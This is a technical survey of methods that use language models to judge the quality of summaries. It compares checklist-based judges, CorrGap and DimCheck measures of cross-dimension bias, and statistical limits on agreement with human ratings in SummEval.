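Averaging within each sub-aspect first prevents double counting, but it still counts a missing capital as heavily as a missing ending. Giving completeness extra weight produces the most sensible order here, though someone has to choose the weight. The strict rule suits cases where any fault is unacceptable, but it can't rank faulty summaries against each other.

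Automatic expansion makes the problem worse, because the weight of a sub-aspect depends on how many questions GPT-4o happened to write about it. When people checked the filtered lists, they often wanted to remove one or two more questions per dimension, mostly because of overlap. Removing them left Mistral-Large's average correlation unchanged at 0.55. One or two duplicates have little influence among more than 20 questions per dimension, but the unchanged correlation doesn't rule out a broader imbalance between sub-aspects.

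The weights could be fitted to human ratings, as in HD-Eval. Lee and colleagues tried this with a linear regression on 20% of SummEval and repeated it with five random samples. The average Spearman correlation rose for two of the 12 models and fell for the other ten. Mistral-Large's, for example, fell from 0.549 to 0.532. It is difficult to estimate a separate weight for each of 23 to 35 overlapping questions from about 320 summaries, so some of the weights probably reflected noise.

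In HD-Eval, fitted weights raised the Pearson correlation from 0.555 to 0.617, but the Spearman correlation only from 0.530 to 0.535. Lee and colleagues reported only rank correlations for their test, so both results are consistent with fitted weights doing little to improve the ranking of summaries. An equal average is a reasonable default for ranking, while fitted weights are more useful if the scores have to match a human scale.

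Weighting the answers can't recover information they don't contain. Lee and colleagues point out that the first half of a long text may be coherent and the second half confused. A single "yes" or "no" to a question about logical flow can't capture this difference, and a long summary may therefore need a separate answer for each part.

### BinEval: questions generated from the task prompt

BinEval, the method that Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Judge*, introduced, returns to questions written by a language model. NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions*, a blogger's notes on the paper, describes the procedure:

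1. A model reads the prompt that describes the task and lists its requirements.
2. It turns each requirement into yes-or-no questions and groups them by dimension.
3. A judge answers each question independently.
4. The score for a dimension is its share of "yes" answers.

The same instructions for writing questions work for any task, so nobody has to choose sub-aspects by hand. Starting from the task's stated requirements should also limit drift, provided the prompt contains proper definitions, which HD-Eval's prompt lacked.

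A formula converts the score to another scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, for example, a share of 0.75 becomes 0.75 × (5 − 1) + 1 = 4. BinEval's overall score is the share of "yes" answers to all questions, so a dimension with 30 questions counts three times as much toward the overall score as a dimension with 10.

According to NotesByLex, BinEval with Claude as the judge had the best average correlation on SummEval among the methods tested, with a Spearman correlation of 0.563 and a Kendall's tau of 0.491. It led on coherence, consistency and fluency, but G-Eval with GPT-4 was better on relevance. Since the two methods used different models, part of BinEval's lead could be due to Claude. But BinEval also beat G-Eval and UniEval when its judge was gpt-oss, a weaker open model, so the choice of model probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

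BinEval's largest gain on SummEval was in consistency. On QAGS, a separate set of human judgements about consistency, it had the best average rank correlations, narrowly ahead of G-Eval. Factual agreement suits this approach because a general question about it combines several checks that can be asked separately, much as a summary can be split into atomic claims.

Cho and colleagues also report that BinEval's scores match the distribution of human scores better than earlier judges' scores, which cluster near the top of the scale. This matters most for coherence and relevance, because the experts' scores for consistency and fluency also cluster near the top.

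The individual answers can also improve the judge. In one version, gpt-oss revised its evaluation prompt based on where its answers conflicted with human ratings, and its correlation on fluency rose by 0.119. In another, it used its disagreements with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and its correlation on consistency rose by 0.136. Relevance did not improve in either case. The version that uses human ratings is a form of training on SummEval, like HD-Eval's fitted weights, so its results aren't comparable with those of a judge developed without such ratings.

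### Why relevance gains so little

Relevance is the weak point of all three methods. NotesByLex suggests that relevance is a holistic judgement that doesn't break cleanly into independent checks.

The three methods in this section use the same questions or sub-aspects for every article. One of CheckEval's seed questions, for example, is whether the summary includes all critical points of the source. A judge answering it has to do nearly the whole task of rating relevance, but chooses from fewer possible answers. The Pyramid method and FineSurE instead list the important facts of each source, which splits the coverage part of relevance into independent checks.

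Questions about coherence and fluency don't have this problem, because a pronoun without a clear referent is a fault in any article. A relevance checklist would be more useful if its questions were specific to the source, such as whether the summary says that the bridge will close, when, and why.

The human ratings could be part of the problem too, since SummEval's experts agreed least on relevance.

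### Training judges on many aspects

The methods described so far mostly prompt general-purpose language models. Another approach is to train a judge on ratings for many narrow aspects, so that it can score new aspects from their descriptions. X-Eval (2023) fine-tunes a model in this way and uses related aspects to help it judge each one. FRABench (2025) provides judgements on fine-grained aspects for training and testing such models.

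More recent work treats the list of criteria as an input that users can change. *RubriX* (2026) introduces a trainable judge for such lists and tests it on SummEval's expert ratings and on checklists for health conversations and legal answers. *RecurSE* (2026) uses CheckEval's questions to test a judge on all 1,600 summaries, again with the share of "yes" answers as the score. Reusing a published checklist makes judges easier to compare, but any drift in its questions carries over to every study that uses it.

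## Whether the four scores measure four different things

A judge can answer separate questions about each dimension and still give four scores that rise and fall together. The definitions may overlap, so that the same fault lowers two scores. The qualities themselves may also occur together, because a system that writes clumsy sentences often gets facts wrong too. Or the judge may form an overall impression and let it influence every score, as SummEval's crowd workers seem to have done.

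The four scores may correlate because their definitions overlap, because good systems do well on all four, or because raters make errors. Overlap is a problem for whoever writes the definitions, but nothing needs fixing if good systems do well on everything. The correlations can look the same in all three cases, so telling the causes apart takes other evidence.

Repetition shows how the scores overlap. If a summary of the Harwick item mentions the cracks twice in different words, SummEval's guidance penalises this under relevance, while BooookScore counts it as a coherence error. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) includes repetition in its definition of fluency. The "camera camera camera" summary repeats both a word and a fact. Of these three scores, SummEval's experts marked it down most on fluency and least on relevance, although only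 the guidance for relevance mentioned redundancy.

### One name for several criteria

Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, studied 165 papers on text generation from 2000 to 2019. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single qualities, under 204 different names. The researchers worked out what each evaluation had really measured and reduced the 204 names to 71 distinct criteria. Many names also had several meanings:

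| Name in the papers | Different meanings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 15 | Grammaticality; readability; resemblance to human writing |
| Readability | 10 | Fluency; usefulness for a task; coherence and fluency together |
| Coherence | 8 | Good order; appropriate content; fluency and grammaticality together |
| Informativeness | 4 | Amount of information; correctness relative to the input |

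These counts are rough. Definitions were missing for 279 of the 478 evaluations and the questions put to raters for 311, so the researchers often had to infer what a criterion meant from other details. In a test on ten other papers, even the five annotators who agreed best had an alpha of only 0.25 on which criterion an evaluation measured. This disagreement also supports the paper's main point, since specialists who read a paper closely often couldn't agree on what it had measured.

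Howcroft and colleagues also found 50 cases where one question to raters combined several criteria. For example, a question about fluency might ask how grammatical and readable a text is. Raters may then weigh the parts differently, as SummEval's experts may have done with relevance. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) describes similar confusion in chatbot evaluation, where nearly half of the "fluency" criteria were really about grammar or naturalness.

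Several projects have tried to standardise the definitions. Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods*, proposed a classification system for deciding which evaluations are comparable. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a form for recording how an experiment was done. For each criterion, researchers record what type of quality it is, whether it concerns form or content, and what raters compare the text with.

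In these terms, SummEval's consistency and relevance both judge content relative to the source, consistency by whether it is correct and relevance by how good it is. Fluency concerns the form of the summary in its own right. This separates the dimensions fairly well, but it leaves unclear where repetition belongs, since repetition can be a fault of form, as when a word is repeated, or of content, as when a fact is.

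*Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, reports a set of criteria that do not overlap. Five of its authors compared the criteria in pairs, making 231 comparisons, the number of pairs among 22 criteria. Their average agreement was 0.72, so even the people who wrote the definitions did not always agree on how the criteria relate.

A larger standard list has 111 criteria. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to match the criteria in 3,334 papers from 2020–2025 to this list, and had to add six more. Two people checked a sample of the matches and gave them average scores of 4.45 and 4.81 out of 5. But the models were given only the name of each criterion, not its definition, so this method can't detect when a paper uses "fluency" to mean something else.

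Yang and colleagues also collected correlations between judges and human raters from 70 papers. The median was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. One would expect this if judges recognise a good text but can't separate its qualities. However, unclear definitions could produce the same pattern, and the papers covered different tasks and models.

### Damaging one quality at a time

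A more direct test is to damage one quality of a text and check which scores fall. If only the grammar changes and the score for factual agreement also falls, the drop can't be explained by grammatical texts also tending to be accurate.

Hu and colleagues began with 1,000 good texts: 400 summaries of news and conversations, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data tables. They made 18 damaged versions of each text, 14 using GPT-4 and four using simple rules. GPT-3.5 then rated the originals and the damaged versions from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, using a detailed definition of each quality.

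The table gives the average fall in GPT-3.5's ratings for six kinds of damage. Faithfulness is close to SummEval's consistency, and informativeness is close to the coverage part of relevance.

| Damage | Main quality damaged | Fluency | Coherence | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Fluency | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Repetition | Fluency | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
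| Sentences in the wrong order | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Missing sentence | Informativeness | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Invented details | Faithfulness | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.23 |
| Contradicted facts | Faithfulness | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 2.52 |

Contradicted facts lowered every score by at least 2.5 points. Some drop in informativeness is reasonable because the correct fact is gone, but the sentences were as fluent and well connected as before. The coherence score fell by 2.91 points when the facts were wrong and by only 0.15 when the sentences were in the wrong order. Spelling mistakes also lowered scores that have nothing to do with spelling, though much less than they lowered fluency.

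Repetition hardly lowered any score, although the definition of fluency explicitly ruled it out. The human annotators ignored that part of the definition too, and told the researchers that repetition is common and easy to overlook.

Hu and colleagues had 40 people compare original and damaged texts to check which scores ought to fall. The majority view matched the researchers' expectations in 94% of cases when people had the detailed definitions and in 77% when they had only the name of the quality, so people need definitions to distinguish the qualities.

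The check used only four original texts. The annotators also compared the two versions side by side, which makes it easy to find the one thing that changed. GPT-3.5 rated each version alone, so the results don't show that people would have distinguished the qualities in the same task.

GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right scores, but it was also more likely to lower the wrong ones. Prometheus, a smaller model trained as a judge, did worst on both counts. More detailed definitions changed GPT-3.5's ratings only slightly, and GPT-3.5 still reacted strongly to grammar errors and contradictions when the prompt named no quality. It did not reliably help to tell the models to apply only the stated criterion, to have them list errors before rating, or to have them check their own evaluations.

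### Where two judge models process errors

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) looked for the cause inside two judge models, Themis and a newer version of Prometheus. GPT-4o inserted one error into each summary of a news article. Four kinds of error affected readability: wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, misspellings, and changed word or sentence order. The other four affected content: wrong names, wrong numbers or dates, wrong pronouns or similar references, and reversed meanings.

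Both models process text in 32 successive layers. The researchers ran a model on a clean summary and on its damaged copy, then copied the internal values at one layer and text position from the clean run into the damaged run. If this restores the original rating, that location helps carry information about the error. They repeated this at different layers and positions, with 200 pairs of summaries for each kind of error.

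The errors differed somewhat in the early layers, where the effect of a wrong preposition spread to the next few words, while the effect of a wrong name or number stayed at the changed word. After that, all eight kinds of error followed much the same route. Around the middle layers, the models passed the information to the end of the prompt, where they produce the rating. The rating became clear at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus, whatever the error.

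A factual error might start to affect a fluency score through a shared route, but the study did not test this. Each judge had one fixed prompt, so the researchers never compared its fluency and consistency ratings of the same damaged summary. Some sharing is unavoidable because every rating must be one of the same five numbers. The main analysis covered only errors that changed the rating, so it can't explain why judges overlook repetition or a missing sentence.

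### How CorrGap works

Damage tests need new texts for each quality, and some qualities, such as relevance, are hard to damage alone. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, introduced a measure that works with existing human ratings. The problem, which they call inter-dimension dependence, is that a summary's other qualities influence the score for the one being judged.

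Their measure, CorrGap, relies on the fact that this influence does little harm if a summary is equally good on every dimension. It does much more harm if the summary is, say, relevant but badly written. The calculation has five steps:

1. Choose a target dimension. Convert the human scores to percentiles, which give a summary's position among all summaries on each dimension. A raw 4 is a typical score for relevance in SummEval but a poor one for consistency.
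2. For each summary, find the difference between its percentile on the target dimension and its average percentile on the others.
3. Take all summaries with the same human score on the target dimension. Put the half with the larger differences in an "uneven" group and the rest in an "even" group. Repeat for every possible score.
4. In each group, correlate the judge's scores with the human scores on the target dimension.
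5. Subtract one correlation from the other and ignore the sign.

CorrGap = |correlation in the even group − correlation in the uneven group| × 100

Here is an invented example with relevance as the target and eight summaries from a larger set:

| Summary | Group | Human relevance score | Relevance percentile | Average percentile on the other dimensions | Judge's relevance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
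| A | Even | 2 | 10 | 15 | 2.1 |
| B | Even | 3 | 30 | 35 | 3.0 |
| C | Even | 4 | 60 | 55 | 3.9 |
| D | Even | 5 | 90 | 85 | 4.8 |
| E | Uneven | 2 | 10 | 80 | 3.4 |
| F | Uneven | 3 | 30 | 75 | 3.6 |
| G | Uneven | 4 | 60 | 20 | 3.2 |
| H | Uneven | 5 | 90 | 25 | 3.8 |

In the even group, the judge puts all six pairs in the same order as the humans, so Kendall's tau is 1. In the uneven group, it wrongly ranks G below E and F, which are less relevant but better in other ways. Four pairs are concordant and two discordant, so tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. CorrGap is therefore 67.

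Each group contains one summary with each human score. Without this matching, one group might contain mostly similar scores, which would lower its correlation even if the judge had no bias. To test whether a gap could be due to chance, Li and Chaturvedi also split the summaries at random 1,000 times, with the same matching, and compare those gaps with the real one.

### Results on SummEval

Li and Chaturvedi tested ten language models with up to three prompting methods: G-Eval, an analysis followed by a rating, and a debate between a grader and a critic. On SummEval, for 22 of the 24 combinations of model and method, the judge's scores agreed less with the experts' on the uneven summaries, and the difference was statistically significant on all four dimensions. For the other two combinations, this was true on three dimensions.

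The largest average gap was 30.0, for Llama 3.3 70B when it wrote an analysis first. Its tau with the experts was about 0.60 on even summaries and 0.30 on uneven ones. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest overall correlation of any judge, at 0.48, but its gap was still 20.3, so a judge that agrees more with the experts doesn't necessarily score the four aspects more independently.

The gap also varied by dimension, averaging 34 for fluency, 32 for coherence, 22 for relevance and 21 for consistency across three models that wrote an analysis first. Researchers use "fluency" and "coherence" to mean many different things, so part of those two gaps may come from the models applying different definitions from the experts. CorrGap can't distinguish this from a model letting its overall impression affect each score, because in both cases the score for one dimension reflects something the experts scored under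 another.

CorrGap allows for qualities that really occur together. If summaries with good content usually have good sentences too, fewer summaries will be very uneven, but an independent judge should still rate the uneven ones as accurately as the others.

### Does CorrGap measure dependence?

FActScore checks each claim separately, so its consistency score should be largely independent of the other dimensions. As one test of whether the scores measure different things, the table compares FActScore's CorrGap for consistency with that of a general judge that writes an analysis and then a rating.

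| Model | FActScore | General judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.0 | 22.4 |

None of FActScore's gaps was significant, while all three of the general judge's were. One would expect this from a working measure, but a judge that gave random scores would also show almost no gap, because its correlation would be near zero in both groups. The comparison doesn't include FActScore's correlation with the experts, so a low correlation could account for some of its advantage.

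The same problem affects the overall score that Li and Chaturvedi use to rank judges, which averages the correlation (times 100) with 100 minus CorrGap. Random scores would get about 50, because their correlation and CorrGap would both be near 0. The best judge in the study got 64.1 and the worst 53.3. Reporting the correlation for uneven summaries directly is safer, since a judge can't do well on that by guessing.

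In a second test, the researchers made artificial scores by adding errors to the human ones. Some errors were random, and others moved a score towards the summary's quality on the other dimensions. On SummEval, CorrGap reliably detected the dependence on other dimensions when it affected a third of the scores. It was less reliable on OpinSummEval, which has only 140 summaries.

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. With purely random errors, the p-values averaged about 24%, but they should average about 50%. Small gaps may therefore appear significant too often, although this is unlikely to explain gaps of 20 or 30 points on 1,600 summaries.

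CorrGap also relies on the human scores being correct. Li and Chaturvedi considered whether overall impressions might have influenced the human raters too. They argued that this would affect each rater differently and so lower agreement on uneven summaries, but agreement was similar in both groups.

This rules out biases that differ between raters, but not one that all of them share. If all three experts scored a clumsy summary too low on relevance, they would still agree with one another. SummEval's second round, in which the experts saw each other's scores, makes a shared bias harder to detect. A judge with the same bias as the experts would match them in both groups, so the judge would wrongly look independent on CorrGap.

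### Checklists and DimCheck

Splitting a dimension into narrow questions should reduce the influence of the judge's overall impression on the score. With Llama 3.3 70B, CheckEval's yes-or-no questions reduced the average gap on SummEval from 30.0 to 25.3, but the correlation with the experts also fell, from 0.46 to 0.43. All four dimensions still had significant gaps.

Li and Chaturvedi developed DimCheck to remove the influence from the judge's written analysis:

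1. The judge analyses the summary on the target dimension and gives a score.
2. A language model reads the analysis along with the definitions of the target dimension and one other dimension. It deletes any remark that concerns the other dimension but not the target.
3. It repeats this for each remaining dimension.
4. If the analysis has changed, the judge gives a new score based on the edited version.

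In one example, a judge rating the relevance of a summary about the footballer Yoshinori Muto objected that it named the wrong club as a partner of Vitesse Arnhem and was unclearly presented. DimCheck deleted both remarks from the analysis, since they concern consistency and coherence. It kept the complaints about missing details and redundant information because the definition of relevance covers them.

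The table compares the methods on SummEval. Each figure for the even group is the sum of the other two columns, with CorrGap first divided by 100.

| Model | Method | Tau, even group | Tau, uneven group | CorrGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Analysis, then rating | 0.599 | 0.299 | 30.0 |
| | CheckEval | 0.523 | 0.270 | 25.3 |
| | DimCheck | 0.585 | 0.306 | 27.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Analysis, then rating | 0.555 | 0.292 | 26.3 |
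| | CheckEval | 0.454 | 0.229 | 22.5 |
| | DimCheck | 0.523 | 0.300 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | Analysis, then rating | 0.537 | 0.284 | 25.3 |
| | CheckEval | 0.529 | 0.282 | 24.7 |
| | DimCheck | 0.542 | 0.303 | 23.9 |

CheckEval did not improve accuracy on the uneven summaries for any of the three models. Its gap is smaller only because it lost more accuracy on the even ones. DimCheck improved accuracy on the uneven summaries by only 0.007 to 0.019, and every dimension still had a significant gap. Averaged over the three models, it lowered CorrGap by 2.5 points on SummEval, about four on opinion summaries, and only about one on conversations and stories, with almost no loss of correlation overall.

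Telling the judge not to let the other dimensions affect its score is a simpler remedy, but on SummEval it slightly widened the gap for all three models. This is consistent with the earlier tests by Hu and colleagues, in which such instructions also failed.

DimCheck had a small effect even though it often found remarks to delete. On SummEval, it edited between 46% and 84% of the analyses, depending on the model. People who compared 60 pairs of analyses agreed with its choices in 95% of cases for Llama and 85% for the other two models. But only 9% to 14% of the scores changed. The judge still has the full summary when it gives the new score, so the faults that prompted the deleted remarks can still influence that score.

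## What agreement with human ratings does and does not show

Nearly every test of a judge, including CorrGap, starts from a correlation with human ratings. A high correlation can have a cause other than the quality the judge is supposed to measure.

### Copying and factual accuracy

SummEval's own results contain an example. Fabbri and colleagues compared dozens of simple measures with the experts' consistency ratings. The table gives some of the system-level correlations (Kendall's tau):

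| Measure | What it measures | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-3 | Three-word sequences that also occur in the reference summaries | 0.71 |
| Density | Length of the passages copied from the source | 0.65 |
| Length | Length of the summary | 0.43 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest series of words in the same order as in a reference | 0.15 |
| Novel trigrams | Share of three-word sequences that don't occur in the source | −0.57 |

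ROUGE-3 doesn't use the source at all. Density does, but it ignores whether the copied words add up to a correct statement. It gives each word in the summary the length of the copied passage that contains it, or zero if the word is new, and averages the results. Here are two invented sentences about the Harwick repairs, which according to the source "should take eight months and cost £4 million":

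| Summary sentence | Correct? | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs should take eight weeks and cost £4 million. | No | 3.6 |
| The work will last eight months for £4 million. | Yes | 1.1 |

Eight of the nine words in the false sentence come from copied four-word passages, so its score is (8 × 4) ÷ 9, or 3.6. The correct sentence scores lower because it uses its own wording.

Density still ranks SummEval's systems well because those that copied made few factual errors. The four extractive systems averaged between 4.97 and 4.99 for consistency. Improve-abs, whose developers rewarded it during training for using new wording, had the lowest average. Copying is therefore a confounder, meaning that it affects both the metric and the human ratings and makes them agree. It probably helps ROUGE-3 agree with the ratings too, since a system that copies an article's phrases is more likely to match references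 that use them.

A tau of 0.71 means that ROUGE-3 orders 116 of the 136 pairs of systems as the experts did. Density does so for 112. A consistency checker has to do clearly better than these two metrics before its correlation is evidence that it checks facts. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a tau of 0.65 on SummEval for a version of SummaC, the entailment method, the same as density's. SummaC may well detect errors that density can't, but the correlation alone doesn't show this, and the two studies may have calculated their figures differently.

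Other metrics have similar problems. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) found signs that metrics that need no reference summary relied on word overlap, perplexity and length. These metrics made many errors when ranking the best abstractive systems of the time. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) notes that such metrics often correlated more strongly with these surface features than with human scores.

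The pattern also changes when summaries copy less of their source. *DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) collected ratings on SummEval's four dimensions for summaries of chat conversations, where summaries have to reword much more of the source. Metrics that did well on coherence and fluency generally did worse on consistency and relevance, whereas on SummEval's news summaries most metrics did best on consistency and fluency. A metric's correlation with consistency on news summaries is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect errors elsewhere.

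### Few systems and many ties

A system-level correlation on SummEval depends on which 16 or 17 systems happened to be in the dataset. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* estimated the resulting uncertainty by bootstrapping:

1. Draw 16 systems at random from the 16 in the dataset, allowing repeats, and draw 100 articles in the same way.
2. Recalculate the correlation for this new selection.
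3. Repeat many times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

For ROUGE-2 and the experts' relevance ratings, the range is −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could rank anywhere from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. The extremes are unlikely, but the range is too wide for us to conclude much about the metric. On an older dataset with 58 systems, the range was narrower, from 0.49 to 0.74.

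More articles would not solve this, because the choice of systems contributed more uncertainty than the choice of articles in one test. The researchers calculated 95% confidence intervals for the correlation from half of the SummEval systems and articles, then checked them against the other half. The intervals contained the new correlation 98% of the time when the bootstrap resampled both systems and articles, but only 70% of the time when it resampled articles alone. Correlations at the level of individual summaries have narrower intervals, but they still come from the same few systems.

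Tied ratings cause a different problem at summary level. Suppose the experts give 14 of an article's 16 summaries a 5 for consistency, one a 3 and one a 2. Only 29 of the 120 pairs have different human scores, and each of those pairs includes at least one of the two lower-rated summaries. A judge that reproduces these ratings has a tau-b of 1, but changing its 3 to a 5 lowers tau-b to 0.72. If the experts give all 16 summaries a 5, tau-b is undefined, and researchers have to decide whether to skip the article or count its correlation as zero. Such articles are probably common, since 89% of SummEval's consistency scores are 5.

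System averages that are close together are also hard to rank, which is why ROUGE's correlation fell almost to 0 when Deutsch and colleagues kept only pairs of systems with similar scores. For ROUGE-1, they set the limit at 0.5 points out of 100, the typical improvement that they found in a survey of summarisation papers. The table compares these close pairs with all pairs:

| Metric and dataset | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
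|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| ROUGE-1, REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| BERTScore, SummEval | 0.77 | 0.42 |

BERTScore compares the words of a summary and a reference by their meaning in context. SummEval's close pairs are the closest fifth, about 24 pairs, so a tau of 0.08 means roughly 13 are in the right order and 11 in the wrong one. With so few pairs, the exact values mean little, but ROUGE's correlation clearly came mostly from easy comparisons.

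The human ranking of systems also depends on which articles are rated. When Deutsch and colleagues drew two random sets of the rated articles and ranked the systems by their human scores on each, the two rankings correlated at no more than 0.80 to 0.85. Measured agreement also depends on details of the calculation. Fabbri and colleagues found a tau of only 0.43 between BERTScore and relevance, compared with 0.77 here. Both studies used the same experts' ratings, but they differed in the number of systems, among other things.

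### The limit set by disagreement among raters

Even a perfect judge's scores can't correlate perfectly with human ratings that contain errors. The highest correlation they can reach depends on how much the raters agree and how many ratings are averaged.

On relevance, pairs of SummEval experts have an average Pearson correlation of 0.54. A judge with a correlation of 0.60 is not necessarily better than an expert, because researchers normally compare a judge with the average of three experts, which is more reliable than one expert's ratings. If three experts give a summary 3, 4 and 5, a judge that gives it a 4 matches the average exactly, while two of the experts are one point away from the average.

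A fairer comparison is with a fourth expert who is as reliable as the other three. If two experts correlate at r, and their errors are independent, the fourth expert's scores should correlate with the average of the three at

r × √3 ÷ √(1 + 2r)

For relevance, this gives 0.65. A judge that measured relevance without any error would reach the square root of the average's reliability, which is √0.78, or 0.88. The table applies the same formulas to all four dimensions:

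| Dimension | Two experts | Fourth expert and average of three | Perfect judge and average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Consistency | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Fluency | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

In the HD-Eval tests, GPT-4's relevance ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with the experts' average. That is higher than the agreement between two experts but slightly lower than the estimate for a fourth expert. On consistency, GPT-4's correlation was only 0.51, so disagreement among the experts explains very little of the shortfall.

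The last two columns are probably too high, because the experts saw each other's scores and their errors may not be independent.

Researchers can also raise agreement by discarding scores that differ from the majority. Gao and Wan used three raters and, when only two agreed, discarded the third score as noise. This removed 18% to 27% of the scores, depending on the dimension, and alpha for the rest was between 0.56 and 0.76. Some of the discarded scores were surely mistakes, but others may have come from the only rater who noticed a fault.

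A judge's agreement with itself can't replace agreement among people, because a judge that misses the same error every time is still consistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that judges agreed with their own repeated ratings more than human raters agreed with one another, but that this consistency didn't guarantee agreement with the experts.

### Which summaries are hard to judge

A judge can rank summaries roughly as people do and still have trouble with different cases. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, tested this with a method from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other traits. They had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate all 1,600 SummEval summaries on the four dimensions. They then fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which predicts each rating from four quantities:

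log (P(next higher score) ÷ P(score)) = summary quality − rater severity − dimension severity − threshold between the two scores

Suppose a summary has a quality of 1.5, the rater has a severity of 0.5, the dimension has a severity of 0.2, and the threshold between a 4 and a 5 is 0.8. Subtracting both severities and the threshold from the quality gives 0, so a 4 and a 5 are equally likely. A stricter rater would be more likely to give a 4 than a 5.

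Cong and colleagues fitted one model to the human ratings and another to the language models' ratings. For each summary and dimension, they calculated the average absolute difference between the actual and predicted ratings, which they call residual hardness. For example, if the model predicts 4.2 for one rater and 3.6 for another, and the raters give 5 and 2, the differences are 0.8 and 1.6, so the residual hardness is 1.2.

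| Comparison of people and models | Correlation of summary quality | Correlation of residual hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 human raters and all 17 models (Spearman) | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| The 3 experts and the 7 largest models (Spearman) | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The main analysis combined the experts with the five crowd workers, whose scores are almost unrelated to the experts'. This helps explain why the correlation for quality is much higher in the second row. But the correlation for hardness stays close to zero, so even with stronger models and better human ratings, the models and the human raters don't struggle with the same cases.

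Cong and colleagues also called a case hard for a group if its residual hardness was above that group's median. 75% of consistency ratings were hard for the models and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% for the models and 57% for people. Fluency and relevance showed almost no difference. These shares are relative, since half of each group's cases must count as hard, so the models' low figure for coherence doesn't mean that they judged it well.

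The word "hardness" can also mislead, because an unusual summary can get a high value without being difficult to rate. The Rasch model gives each summary a single quality value for all four dimensions. If a well-written summary contains a false statement, its consistency ratings will be far below the prediction even if every rater correctly gives it a 2. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that a high value can reflect poor model fit as well as disagreement among raters.

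They also tried to predict from the text which cases would be easy for people but hard for models. The predictions were only modestly better than chance. A randomly chosen case from this group got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen case outside it 63% of the time, or 72% for relevance alone. For consistency, the useful signs included the number of digits and negations. The predictions are too weak to identify individual errors, but they could help decide which summaries people should check first.

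### Turning the rating scale around

If 1 means "excellent" instead of 5, a judge should change the number it gives but not its opinion of the summary. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested seven judges in this way on five benchmarks. On SummEval, the judges rated coherence, consistency and relevance, but not fluency:

1. Rate every summary on the normal scale.
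2. Rate it again on the same scale to see how often the judge repeats its own score.
3. Rate it on the reversed scale, and convert the score by subtracting it from 6.
4. Subtract the share of matching scores in the reversed test from the share in the repeat test.

The difference is the agreement lost by reversing the scale, beyond the judge's ordinary variation. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores on the normal scale and the human ratings of individual summaries.

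| Judge | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Agreement lost | Tau with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 0.249 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 0.169 | 0.39 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78% | 71% | 0.077 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 0.042 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 mini | 80% | 76% | 0.042 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 0.027 | 0.35 |

Gemma 4 had the highest correlation with the human ratings of all seven judges, but it lost the second most agreement when the scale changed. Its scores evidently depended on the numbers as well as their descriptions, which a correlation on one scale can't show. Testing only the reversed scale would also have been misleading, since Gemma 4 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally stable there, but Gemma 4 is far more repeatable otherwise.

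Six of the seven judges lost the most agreement on coherence or relevance and the least on consistency. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge can check consistency against the source but has to form its own standard for coherence and relevance. The seventh judge, GPT-5.4, lost the most on consistency.

Reversing the scale also changed every judge's ranking of the systems. The two rankings correlated at 0.96 for Gemma 4 but at 0.82 for GPT-4o mini. Averaging the normal and converted scores raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.010 to 0.021 for six judges and lowered it by 0.002 for GPT-5.4. Averaging any two runs can reduce random variation, but Gemma 4 gives nearly the same scores each time, so its gain of 0.015 probably came from reversing the scale.

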